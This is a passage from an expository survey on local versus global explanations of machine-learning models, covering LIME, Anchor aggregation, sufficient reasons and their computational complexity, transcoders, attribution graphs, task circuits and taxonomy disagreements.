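Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on their classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism. They trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words. The original was more accurate on the newsgroup test posts (94.0% vs. 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% vs. 69.0%), so anyone choosing by newsgroup accuracy would have picked the classifier that generalized worse.

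Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers with no expertise in machine learning which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers saw explanations of six documents, with up to six words for each classifier. When SP-LIME picked the documents, 89% of the workers chose the better classifier. Fewer did when the documents were picked at random.

The workers could also repair the original classifier by marking words for removal over three rounds. They removed an average of 200 words when SP-LIME chose the documents they saw and 157 when the documents were chosen at random. The classifiers repaired with SP-LIME did better on the web pages.

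Describing a whole model is much harder than noticing that one of two classifiers relies on email headers, so these results don't show that six explanations are enough to do it.

In another experiment, people had to generalise from explanations of single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who suggested that the classifier might be using snow rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3. But snow always pushed this classifier towards "wolf", and generalising is harder when a feature's effect varies between inputs.

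### Adding up the scores for each word

A program can also explain every document, instead of a selected few, and combine each word's scores. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) does this with Anchor, a later method from the developers of LIME. Anchor keeps one word in place while a language model replaces other words at random. If the classifier's prediction stays the same often enough, the word is an anchor.

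Mor and colleagues point out a problem with each of the obvious ways to combine anchors. Adding up the number of times a word is an anchor can give a very common word a high score, because Anchor sometimes makes mistakes and may falsely mark that word many times. Dividing by the number of times the word occurs favors rare words, because a word that appears once and happens to be an anchor gets the highest possible score.

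They propose a correction based on a simple statistical model, in which α is the probability that an anchor is genuine:

q(w) = (1/α) · (w's share of all anchors) − (1/α − 1) · (w's share of all other word occurrences)

Suppose a classifier labels some toy reviews as spam, and these reviews contain 1,000 anchors and 99,000 other word occurrences. With α = 0.5 and invented counts, the methods rank three words differently:

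| Word | Occurrences | Times an anchor | Square root of anchors | Anchors per occurrence | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,000 | 60 | 7.7 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| Christmas | 60 | 49 | 7.0 | 0.82 | 0.098 |
| kazoo | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The square root, which SP-LIME also uses, ranks "the" first, and the average ranks "kazoo" first. Only the corrected score ranks "Christmas" first, and that word was among the most influential for the spam label in one of Mor and colleagues' experiments.

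Explaining every word of every document is also slow. Applying Anchor directly to 10,000 documents took almost two days. Mor and colleagues made the combined calculation up to 30 times faster, partly by skipping words that were unlikely to reach the top of the list.

These scores are calculated separately for each predicted class, so the list is a class explanation, even though Mor and colleagues call it global. Merging the classes can hide a word's effect on each one.

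### When the average is zero

Suppose a model classifies "good" and "not bad" as positive, and "bad" and "not good" as negative. Its positive score is 1 for a positive prediction and 0 for a negative one. The effect of "not" is the score with the word minus the score without it.

| Text | Score | Score without "not" | Effect of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| not good | 0 | 1 | −1 |

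If the two texts are equally common, the average effect is 0, and a global summary would make it seem that the model ignores "not". The average is +1 among positive predictions, where "not" looks like praise, and −1 among negative predictions, where it looks like criticism. All three averages are correct, but none of them shows that the model uses "not" to reverse the effect of the next word.

SP-LIME ignores the signs, which solves part of the problem. "Not" would then rank as important, but the ranking wouldn't show whether it raises or lowers the score. The selected reviews might not show this either. Once the explanation of "not bad" is in the set, SP-LIME treats "not" as covered. If another review has already covered "good", adding "not good" doesn't increase coverage, and the reader never sees "not" lower a score.

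The average also depends on which reviews the researcher collects. If nine out of ten reviews with "not" contain "not good", the average effect becomes −0.8, although the model is the same.

Combining explanations is difficult because the effect of "not" depends on another word. Scoring pairs of words would preserve this dependence, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, too many for anyone to read.

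The same example shows why picturing the levels as nested circles is misleading. To explain "not bad" locally, the program deletes words and tests how the model classifies the resulting nearby texts. One of these is "bad", which the model classifies as negative. The neighbourhood of this positive prediction therefore extends beyond the class of positive predictions. This is necessary because a program that tested only texts with the same predicted label could not identify what would change the label.

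Grouping texts by their correct label doesn't help, since deleting "not" changes the correct label too.

### When a good summary gets one case wrong

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the original across all inputs. Suppose that of 1,000 texts, 480 read "good", 480 read "bad", 20 read "not good" and 20 read "not bad". A surrogate that answers "positive" whenever the text contains "good" agrees with the model on 960 texts, a fidelity of 96%. But for "not bad" it predicts "negative" because "good" is absent, which is wrong about both the model's prediction and its cause.

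Comparing the two labels easily reveals this kind of error, but an error in the reason alone is harder to detect. Suppose that "superb" and "Oscar" almost always appear in the same reviews, and that the model responds only to "superb" while the surrogate responds only to "Oscar". Their labels would match on nearly every review, but the surrogate's reason would be wrong each time it predicted "positive".

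Ribeiro and colleagues measured how well a global approximation explains single predictions. They compared LIME with the Parzen method, which approximates the whole classifier and then uses the gradient of that approximation at the input. So that they could check the explanations, they trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words that each prediction depended on. The Parzen method found far fewer, which Ribeiro and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of approximating a classifier that takes so many different words as inputs.

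The Parzen explanations still had some value. In a simulated test of whether users could tell which predictions to trust, they scored between 82 and 94 out of 100 across classifiers and datasets, compared with 92 to 97 for LIME.

### Reasons that guarantee a prediction

Averages and approximations can be wrong about single cases. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* studies explanations that hold without exception and proves how their local and global versions are related.

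A sufficient reason is a set of input features that, once fixed, guarantees the model's prediction whatever the other features are. The paper mostly considers features with two possible values, such as whether a word is present or absent. For a model f and an input x, a set S of features is a local sufficient reason if

f(x_S; z_S̄) = f(x) for every possible input z

Here the features in S keep their values from x, and all the others take theirs from z. S is a global sufficient reason if the condition also holds for every x.

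A sufficient reason is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" if a review contains "great" OR "superb". For a review with both words, the presence of either word alone is a sufficient reason. For a review with neither, the only minimal sufficient reason is the absence of both.

The only minimal global reason is {great, superb}. Knowing whether "great" is present isn't enough, because "superb" could change the prediction in a review without "great".

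The two local reasons for the review with both words are equally correct. Camburu shows that a prediction often has several correct explanations in terms of its input features, although many methods seem designed as if there were only one. This matters when a program combines explanations. If 1,000 reviews contain both words and the program always tries to drop "great" first, it will report "superb" 1,000 times and "great" never.

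A single prediction can have very many local reasons. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" if a review contains at least five of ten listed words. For a review with all ten, any five are a minimal sufficient reason, which gives 252 different explanations of one prediction. If the classifier instead requires ten of twenty words, a review with all twenty has 184,756. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* proves that with n features the number can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n, whereas there is always exactly one minimal global reason, which in these examples is the full list of words.

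### How the local reasons fit together

The paper connects the levels through contrastive reasons. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to flip a prediction. Every global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing the features in a contrastive reason could flip the prediction while every feature in the global reason stayed fixed, so the global reason would not be sufficient.

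Conversely, if a set of features shares a feature with every contrastive reason for every input, no change to the remaining features can flip any prediction, so the set is a global sufficient reason. Mathematicians call a set a hitting set if it shares at least one element with every set on a list.

In the paper's example, the contrastive reasons are {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}. No single feature appears in all three, but {2,4} includes at least one feature from each, so the paper concludes that {2,4} is the smallest global sufficient reason.

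But {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} also hit all three sets and are just as small. Since a model has only one minimal global reason, the three sets they hit can't be the complete list for any real model.

Suppose that changing features 1 and 2 together flips a prediction. If feature 1 is changed first and then feature 2, one of the two steps must flip the prediction, so a single feature is a contrastive reason either for the original input or for the input with only feature 1 changed. A complete list of contrastive reasons therefore always contains some single features, and a hitting set must include all of them. If the only single features on the list are 2 and 4, then {2,4} is the only minimal hitting set.

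This is also why the minimal global reason is unique. It consists of every feature that can flip at least one prediction by itself.

Local explanations do combine exactly in this case, but only if the list covers every possible input. The result shows which features matter but not how. For example, a classifier that requires both "great" and "superb" has the same global reason, {great, superb}, as one that accepts either word, so that set isn't enough to work out the reason for a particular prediction.

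### Which level is harder to compute?

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* proves that whether a whole model is harder to explain than a single prediction depends on the type of model. The table shows how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason.

| Model | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

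An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder.

A small linear model shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a review is positive if

5·great + 2·funny − 3·dull − 1·long > 0

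where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For a review with "great" and "funny" but neither of the other words, the total is 7. To explain this prediction, a program can rank the features by how much changing each one would lower the total, and fix the largest until the rest can't bring it down to 0. Fixing "great" is enough, because the lowest possible total is then 5 − 3 − 1 = 1.

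A global reason has to include every word that could change a label. "Long" never does, even though its weight isn't zero. It could only matter if the weights of the other words in the review added up to exactly 1, and no combination of 5, 2 and −3 does. The global reason is therefore {great, funny, dull}. Checking this takes eight sums here, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra word.

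In a decision tree, a program can find the global reason by comparing pairs of leaves, but finding the smallest local reason may require searching an enormous number of feature sets. In a neural network, even checking whether one set is sufficient is hard, and finding the smallest local reason also requires searching through many candidate sets. Finding the global reason doesn't require this search because there is only one minimal answer, so a program can test the features one at a time with neural network verification software.

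Whether local or global explanations are harder to compute can depend on the question. Checking whether a feature is necessary for one of a neural network's predictions is easy, because in this setting it only requires changing that feature and running the model again. Checking whether the feature is necessary for every prediction is coNP-complete.

The paper calls a model more interpretable at a given level if the explanation is easier to compute at that level. This is a narrower idea than being easy to understand. For example, a program might quickly find the global reason for a decision tree but produce a list of 9,000 words that no one would want to read.

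### Guarantees about texts nobody writes

A guarantee over all possible inputs suits language poorly because it must hold even for nonsense, and most combinations of words are nonsense. A word belongs in the global reason if it can change the label of even one such text. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) notes that global sufficient reasons often include nearly every input feature. For a film-review classifier, that could mean most of the vocabulary.

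Local guarantees have a similar problem. "Great" may be the main reason a model classifies a review as positive, but it isn't a sufficient reason if the model correctly classifies "a great disappointment" as negative. As models get better at handling context, it takes more words to guarantee a prediction.

Bassan and colleagues therefore study reasons that hold with a probability of at least δ over some distribution D of inputs. For a local reason, the condition is

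Pr_z∼D( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

This is the probability that another input gets the same prediction as x, given that it matches x on the features in S. For a global reason, the average of this probability over all inputs x must be at least δ.

Taking the average changes the mathematics. Suppose a model answers "positive" unless a text contains "bad" without "not", and that texts with neither word, only "not", only "bad", or both are equally common. The model classifies a text with both words as positive. The probability of the same prediction is 75% if S is empty, 50% if S contains only "bad", and 100% if S contains both words. With δ = 0.7, the empty set is a sufficient reason but {bad} is not, so adding a word to a sufficient local reason can make it insufficient.

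The global average never falls when S grows. In this example, it rises from 62.5% with nothing fixed to 75% with "bad" fixed and 100% with both fixed.

Because of this property, Bassan and colleagues can find a minimal global reason for a decision tree in polynomial time, while finding a minimal local one is NP-hard. The same holds for neural networks if D is a fixed dataset. They also prove that, in that setting, a program can get within a constant factor of the smallest global reason, but that no constant factor can be guaranteed for local reasons.

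Using a dataset avoids nonsense texts but creates a different problem for language, because long texts rarely share many words. If only one review in the dataset contains both "handsome" and "suspense", those two words count as a perfect sufficient reason for its label, regardless of how the model uses them, because the program has no other review to compare it with.

Anchor avoids this shortage by using a language model to generate its comparison texts, but the result then depends partly on which words that model produces. The same is true of the counterfactual method MiCE.

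## Are explanations of a model's internal computation local or global?

A sufficient reason identifies the input features that determine a prediction, but not how the model gets from those features to its output. Mechanistic interpretability addresses that question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Its explanations can have both a local and a global part, although some surveys call them all global. For example, an attribution graph, one of the field's main recent tools, is local because it explains a single token of a single response, but it relies partly on weights that are the same for every prompt, and that part is global.

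### Latent features and transcoders

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token, and each layer reads the list and adds to its values. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, contain many neurons and process each token separately.

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, where the model represents more patterns than it has neurons and spreads each pattern over many of them. They therefore look for latent features, learned directions or units inside the model that respond to a recognisable pattern, such as Polish surnames. An input feature, by contrast, is part of the text, such as a word.

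A sparse autoencoder finds latent features by learning to rebuild a list of activations from a few active units out of a very large number. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used a transcoder instead, which learns to imitate what a feed-forward layer does. From the layer's input x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

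The list z holds one activation per latent feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of W_enc, which determines how strongly the feature responds. It also has a decoder vector, a column of W_dec, which is what the feature adds to the output when active. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term keeps the transcoder's output close to the real layer's output. The second penalises feature activations, so that only a few features activate on any one token.

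Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

### One edge, two parts

Suppose latent feature A responds to Polish surnames, and latent feature B, in a later layer, responds to people's names in general. Dunefsky and colleagues show that A's direct contribution to B at a given token is

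z_A(x) × (d_A · e_B)

where z_A(x) is A's activation, d_A is A's decoder vector and e_B is B's encoder vector. The first factor depends on the input. The second uses only the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every input.

Suppose the second factor is 0.4. If A's activation is 3.0 on a prompt with a Polish surname, A contributes 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2 to B. On a prompt where A is inactive, it contributes 0 × 0.4 = 0. The 1.2 is a local explanation of B's activity on the first prompt, while the 0.4 is a global fact about how the two features connect.

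An experiment on a single prompt can show that A affects B on that prompt, but not whether English surnames would also activate B, or whether A is sometimes active without B. The weights help answer these questions because they show what else could activate B. In the original feed-forward layer, the effect of A on B through the neurons changes with the input, so a researcher could measure it on one prompt or average it over many, but could not separate out a part that stays the same across inputs.

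Even a constant weight of 0.4 doesn't guarantee that A activates B. If other features contribute −2.0 on some prompt, A's contribution of 1.2 isn't enough to activate B.

### Building an attribution graph

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) extends this idea to whole models. It explains how an 18-layer language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

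First, they replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The largest version for this model had 10 million features.

Next, they freeze the parts of the computation that would keep contributions from adding up. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each head draws on each earlier token) and the numbers by which it divides its activations to normalise them. They then treat both as constants.

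The transcoder is imperfect, so the third step adds error terms. If a real layer outputs 5.0 at some point and the transcoder outputs 4.6, the program adds a constant 0.4. After this correction, every activation and output matches the original model's on this prompt.

Finally, the program traces the edges between the graph's nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the active latent features, the errors and the likely next tokens. An edge's weight is the activation of its source times the total weight of the frozen paths to its target. Because everything between features is now linear, the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation threshold. Feature B might get 1.2 from the surname feature, 0.5 from another feature, −0.3 from a third and 0.1 from an error term, for a total of 1.5.

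A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program prunes the graph. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) instead keeps the 4,096 most influential features, then prunes to the smallest subgraph with 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence.

People then group and label what remains. Ameisen and colleagues combined three features that responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the initial "D" mattered here. The finished graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for saying each word's first letter, and end at "DAG".

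### Exact on one prompt

Without the frozen values and error terms, the full replacement model chose the same top token as the original on only about 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues used only ones that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

With the corrections, the match is exact, but only for the prompt on which they were measured. If "Regional" replaced "Digital", the heads might attend to different tokens and the transcoder would make different errors, so the program would have to measure all the constants again. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore calls the frozen model locally linear around its input.

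Under Fossemò and colleagues' definition, the region where the match is certain contains a single input. A perfect match on one input proves little, so Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in the original model and compared the results with the graph's predictions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off.

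They also made the same changes in the frozen model and the original. One layer later, the effects had similar directions in both models (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses about one prompt, but each important path still has to be tested with its own experiment.

### Why did the model look at "Sally"?

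Freezing attention also leaves out some of what people most want to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that features for the earlier "Sally" promote the answer, but not why the attention heads attended to that word, because the attention pattern is held fixed.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the pattern with pairs of latent features, one at the token the head attends from and one at the token it attends to. On this prompt, the relevant heads attended more to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" while computing these heads' attention, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

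This version uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the effects that pass through feed-forward layers are no longer linear. Its edges explain more of the computation on one prompt, but they no longer have a clean global factor. Kamath and colleagues warn that they may be highly "local" to the prompt.

### Local in the network

"Local" can also refer to a place in the network. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu et al., 2024) uses "local circuit" for the part of the model that activates a given intermediate feature, in contrast to an end-to-end circuit, which runs from the input to the output.

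One of their local circuits activates a feature in GPT-2 for text inside square brackets. They studied it with strings such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". Features for opening brackets raise its activation and features for closing brackets lower it. At the "3", the main positive contribution was 314% of the final activation, and negative contributions offset the excess.

This circuit occupies only the first two layers of the network, but it could apply to any text with brackets. Its scope is therefore much wider than that of the graph for "DAG", which runs through the whole network but explains one token. Ge and colleagues also use transcoders for feed-forward layers and point out that, because the weights are constant, we can reasonably expect the same connections on new inputs unless other features interfere.

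### Can we read the weights for every prompt?

If part of each edge is constant, a researcher could try to ignore prompts altogether and map the constant parts. Ameisen and colleagues call these global weights. For a cross-layer transcoder, the weight from feature s to feature t is

V_st = (Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ) · e_t

where d_s,ℓ is what s adds at layer ℓ, and the sum covers the layers from s up to, but not including, the layer of t.

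The main difficulty is interference. Millions of features share far fewer activations, so their vectors overlap, and two features can have a large weight between them even if no real text activates both. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many had no clear relation to games.

One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

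V_st × average of [a_s if a_t > 0, otherwise 0]

Here a_s and a_t are the features' activations, and the average is over a large set of texts. Suppose the surname feature's weight of 0.4 is multiplied by an average of 0.03, giving 0.012. An interfering weight of 2.0 between features that are never active together gives 0, so the smaller weight now ranks higher.

A variant that also accounts for how active the target is made many more of the game feature's connections understandable. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) criticises this variant because its results depend on the texts as well as the weights. The variant also hides inhibition. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so an important negative weight becomes 0.

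Golimblevskaia and colleagues instead trust only weights that are far larger than the rest, and then run the model to check the tokens these weights point to. They need this check because some strong weights do not correspond to connections that hold in every context.

Global weights also miss effects that pass through attention. If a head carries feature A's output to a later token, A's contribution there is 3.0 × 0.4 times the head's attention to A's token. The contribution is 1.08 on a prompt where that attention is 0.9, and 0.12 on a prompt where it is 0.1, although A's activation and the weights are the same on both. Ameisen and colleagues use global weights that include only direct paths within one token, and they found most global connections hard to understand.

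Arithmetic was an exception. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most connections between these features made sense. The graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promotes answers ending in 5. The global weights show the same arrangement for other digits, such as 7 and 8. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which fits the idea that the two paths are separate.

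### Circuits for a task

The addition map covers thousands of prompts but only one kind of problem. A circuit is a small part of a model that is responsible for a particular behaviour, and researchers often look for one circuit per task. Explanations of a single task fall between explanations of one prompt and explanations of the whole model, like the cohorts discussed earlier. An early example is the set of attention heads that Vig and colleagues identified as involved in gender bias.

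A task circuit is a good summary only if the model uses roughly the same parts on each prompt. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with five models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they built a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from the 10% of units with the highest attribution. The task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. Its reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. For example, if a prompt's circuit has 20 units and 17 are in the task circuit, the share is 85%.

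They also switched off each circuit and measured how much accuracy fell. The specificity gap is how much more a task's accuracy falls when its own circuit is switched off than when another task's circuit is.

| Units in the circuit | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

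Circuits made of large parts are stable across prompts but reveal little about any particular task. Building circuits from neurons instead makes them specific to the task, but they then differ from prompt to prompt. In a preliminary test on one model, Gemma-2-2B, latent features did not resolve this trade-off, because they were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about equally specific.

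The circuit found also depends on the attribution method. For circuits made of large parts, two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of the methods, applied to two different tasks, gave circuits with an overlap of 0.56. The phrase "the addition circuit" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the units and the method.

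Some narrower groups of parts do seem stable and specific. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that give instructions. On average, the two styles shared 73% of a task's "lexical task heads", attention heads whose outputs correspond to words related to the task. One head in a Llama model produced words related to "cities" for both styles of prompt about capitals, but words related to "companies" for a task about products. The analysis included only heads that were consistently active when the model answered correctly, which may partly explain why it found more stability.

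### From one graph to many prompts

Researchers have tried several ways to find out whether a single graph generalises. The most direct is to make a graph for every example. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* for prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to output "a" or "an" before "accountant".

Some of the graphs for the Qwen-3 models contained features for the planned word. To find such features in every example, Hanna and Ameisen selected those that were active on the last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of their ten most activating texts. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an" but hardly affected their choice of "a", the more common article. A graph for the accountant sentence alone could not have shown this difference.

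*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) starts from one graph and tests its features on a few related prompts. On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature was active on "is" and looked like a feature for that word. On other prompts, it was active on various small words just before "capital", so "say capital" was a better label.

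The program put 458 of the graph's features into eight groups and compared the result with a graph that people grouped by hand. Completeness is the share of edges into the graph's nodes that comes from grouped features, weighted by influence on the output. Replacement is the share of influence from prompt to output that flows through grouped features.

| | Automatic groups | Groups made by hand |
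|---|---|---|
| Features | 458 | 21 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Successful swaps | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

The automatic version scores better partly because it includes many more features, so the swaps are a fairer test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for another state and strengthened those for Texas, then checked whether the model answered "Austin". The swaps worked almost equally well with both versions' features and never worked with random ones.

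The automatic method worked less well on some other subjects. Swaps succeeded for 78% of pairs of fictional characters and their authors, but only 42% for products and company founders and 19% for paintings and painters' first names. These figures are somewhat inflated because Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of features and strengths for each pair and counted only the best result.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) groups features by their roles across a set of prompts. Its program records which input tokens activate each feature and which outputs the feature promotes. Two features are similar if they match in both respects, averaged over the prompts where both appear in the graph. A language model then describes each group, and a second one uses the description to predict the group's scores. On questions about state capitals, automatic descriptions predicted the input scores about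 as well as human descriptions did (average correlations of 0.77 versus 0.78) and predicted the output scores better (0.81 versus 0.65).

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) searches many computational graphs for structural signs that a reasoning step is faulty.

### Labels for latent features

A label such as "Polish surnames" is global because it describes how a latent feature behaves on any input. But researchers usually base the label on a small number of local observations of texts that strongly activate the feature, and these observations can be misleading.

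In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They were misled by the text that followed the feature's activations in the examples. They could correct the label by testing all 10,000 sums, but nobody can list every possible input for a feature about, say, harmful requests.

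A feature's label can also be too general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature that promoted the word was active in only some of the contexts, so the label "say 'during'" would be too broad for any one of them.

Researchers can label some features from the weights, without example texts. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they identified it as a feature for mainly Polish surnames.

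This works best for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. For other features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues return to examples, but they sample 100 texts from the feature's whole range of activation and keep only the tokens that contributed to the activation. Arora and colleagues found that context matters even for neurons fairly early in a model. In a 32-layer Llama model, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

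## Why does the same method end up in different categories?

An attribution graph is local because it explains one token of one response. Yet *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) lists circuit tracing as a global method. The label may refer to circuits for whole tasks, which it would fit better than a graph of one prompt. Shilpika and colleagues describe research on a model's internal computation as a third level, beside local explanations and global analyses of behaviour and knowledge.

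People often put the same method in different categories. Usually they agree about how the method works but use "local" and "global" to describe different things about it.

### Four methods out of six

*Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2022) reviews ten taxonomies of explanation methods, including the one by Guidotti and colleagues. Most of them separate local from global methods and post-hoc from intrinsic ones. Six methods appear in more than one taxonomy, and four of those are classified differently across them. One of the four is LIME, which most taxonomies list as local but one lists as both local and global.

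Six methods is a small sample. The count also includes disagreements about whether a method is post-hoc or intrinsic, so the share for scope alone may be lower. But other papers provide many more examples.

Madsen and colleagues classify influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, as local. *SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) uses "global" for any explanation of a model's decisions through influential training data, which would include influence functions. Its text classifier explains each prediction in two ways. For a text containing the phrase "the good soup", the local part gives that phrase a high score. The global part searches the training data for the phrases closest to the text in the model's internal representation, and finds "great food" and "excellent taste". Both parts explain a single prediction, because a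 different text would bring up different phrases.

Class explanations are also sometimes called global. *ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) defines a global explanation as one that describes a classifier's general behaviour "for an entire class". Its method explains classifiers that work on tables of data, such as loan applications. The program generates artificial inputs, runs the classifier on them, and looks for combinations of feature values that tend to occur with each label. It finds these combinations with a topic model, a statistical tool for finding words that often appear together in documents. One topic for rejected loans might combine low income with high debt, and another might describe an unstable employment history. The global explanation of "rejected" lists every topic strongly linked to that label, and the local explanation of one rejection lists the topics that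 fit that applicant. Madsen and colleagues would call the first list a class explanation.

Labels can vary even within a single paper. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, lists the scope of 24 methods in a table. Four of these train a classifier as a probe, and one is marked as local, two as global and one as both. The local label may reflect that this probe studies the representations of individual tokens, but all four learn from many texts. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give attention patterns as an example of a global explanation in their main text, but an appendix lists attention rollout, which combines attention patterns across layers, as local.

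### A definition based on fitting

Søgaard thinks the usual definitions cause some of the disagreement. One of the ten taxonomies defines global explanations as independent of any particular input. It's unclear whether TCAV meets this definition, because it learns one direction for a concept such as "striped" but then computes a separate sensitivity for each photo.

Søgaard's alternative looks at how a method produces its explanation. A method is global if and only if it includes at least one "inductive function", meaning a step that fits parameters by minimising an error over a sample of inputs. Every other method is local. One example of an inductive function is linear approximation, which minimises an error of the form

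ℓ(v(x), w(x))

Here w is the model, v is a linear function, and ℓ measures how far apart their outputs are on an input x. Training a probe is another example. Gradients and attention weights are local, because a program can compute them for a single text without fitting anything.

The definition has a sensible motivation, since a fitted explanation usually depends on whether its sample is representative, while a gradient doesn't depend on a sample. Søgaard also wanted to classify methods independently of how people use them. If a researcher averages the gradients for 10,000 reviews, the result describes the model's general behaviour, but the method is still local. In Søgaard's view, people can always apply local methods globally in this way, but can't apply global methods locally.

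A strict definition also lets us prove things about a whole category. For example, Søgaard argues that a global method can at best match the model up to some expected error, and only on inputs from the same distribution as its sample. A probe's results may therefore not hold for texts unlike those it was trained on.

### Where the definition leads

Under this definition, TCAV is global because it trains a linear classifier to find its concept direction. Kim and colleagues also call it global, but Madsen and colleagues put concept explanations in the class category. The definition would split that category. The natural indirect effect, which Vig and colleagues used to study gender bias, would be local because it requires no fitting, even though they averaged it over many prompts.

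The definition also makes challenge datasets local. These are collections of difficult test inputs, such as the HANS sentence pairs. Søgaard counts them as local because the inputs do not have to be representative, and the HANS sentences, which come from templates, are not. But Madsen and colleagues count tests of this kind as global, and their label is more useful to a reader. The HANS results describe a pattern across many pairs, and no single pair could show that BERT relied on shortcuts. The results also don't explain why BERT gave a particular answer, which a reader would expect from a local explanation.

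Methods with the same purpose can also end up in different categories. Influence functions, TracIn and representer points all identify the training examples behind a prediction. Søgaard lists influence functions as local and the other two as global, while Madsen and colleagues keep all three in one row.

If explanations were classified by the data used to fit them, attribution graphs would become global because they need a transcoder trained on many texts, and a printout of all the model's weights would become local because printing involves no fitting.

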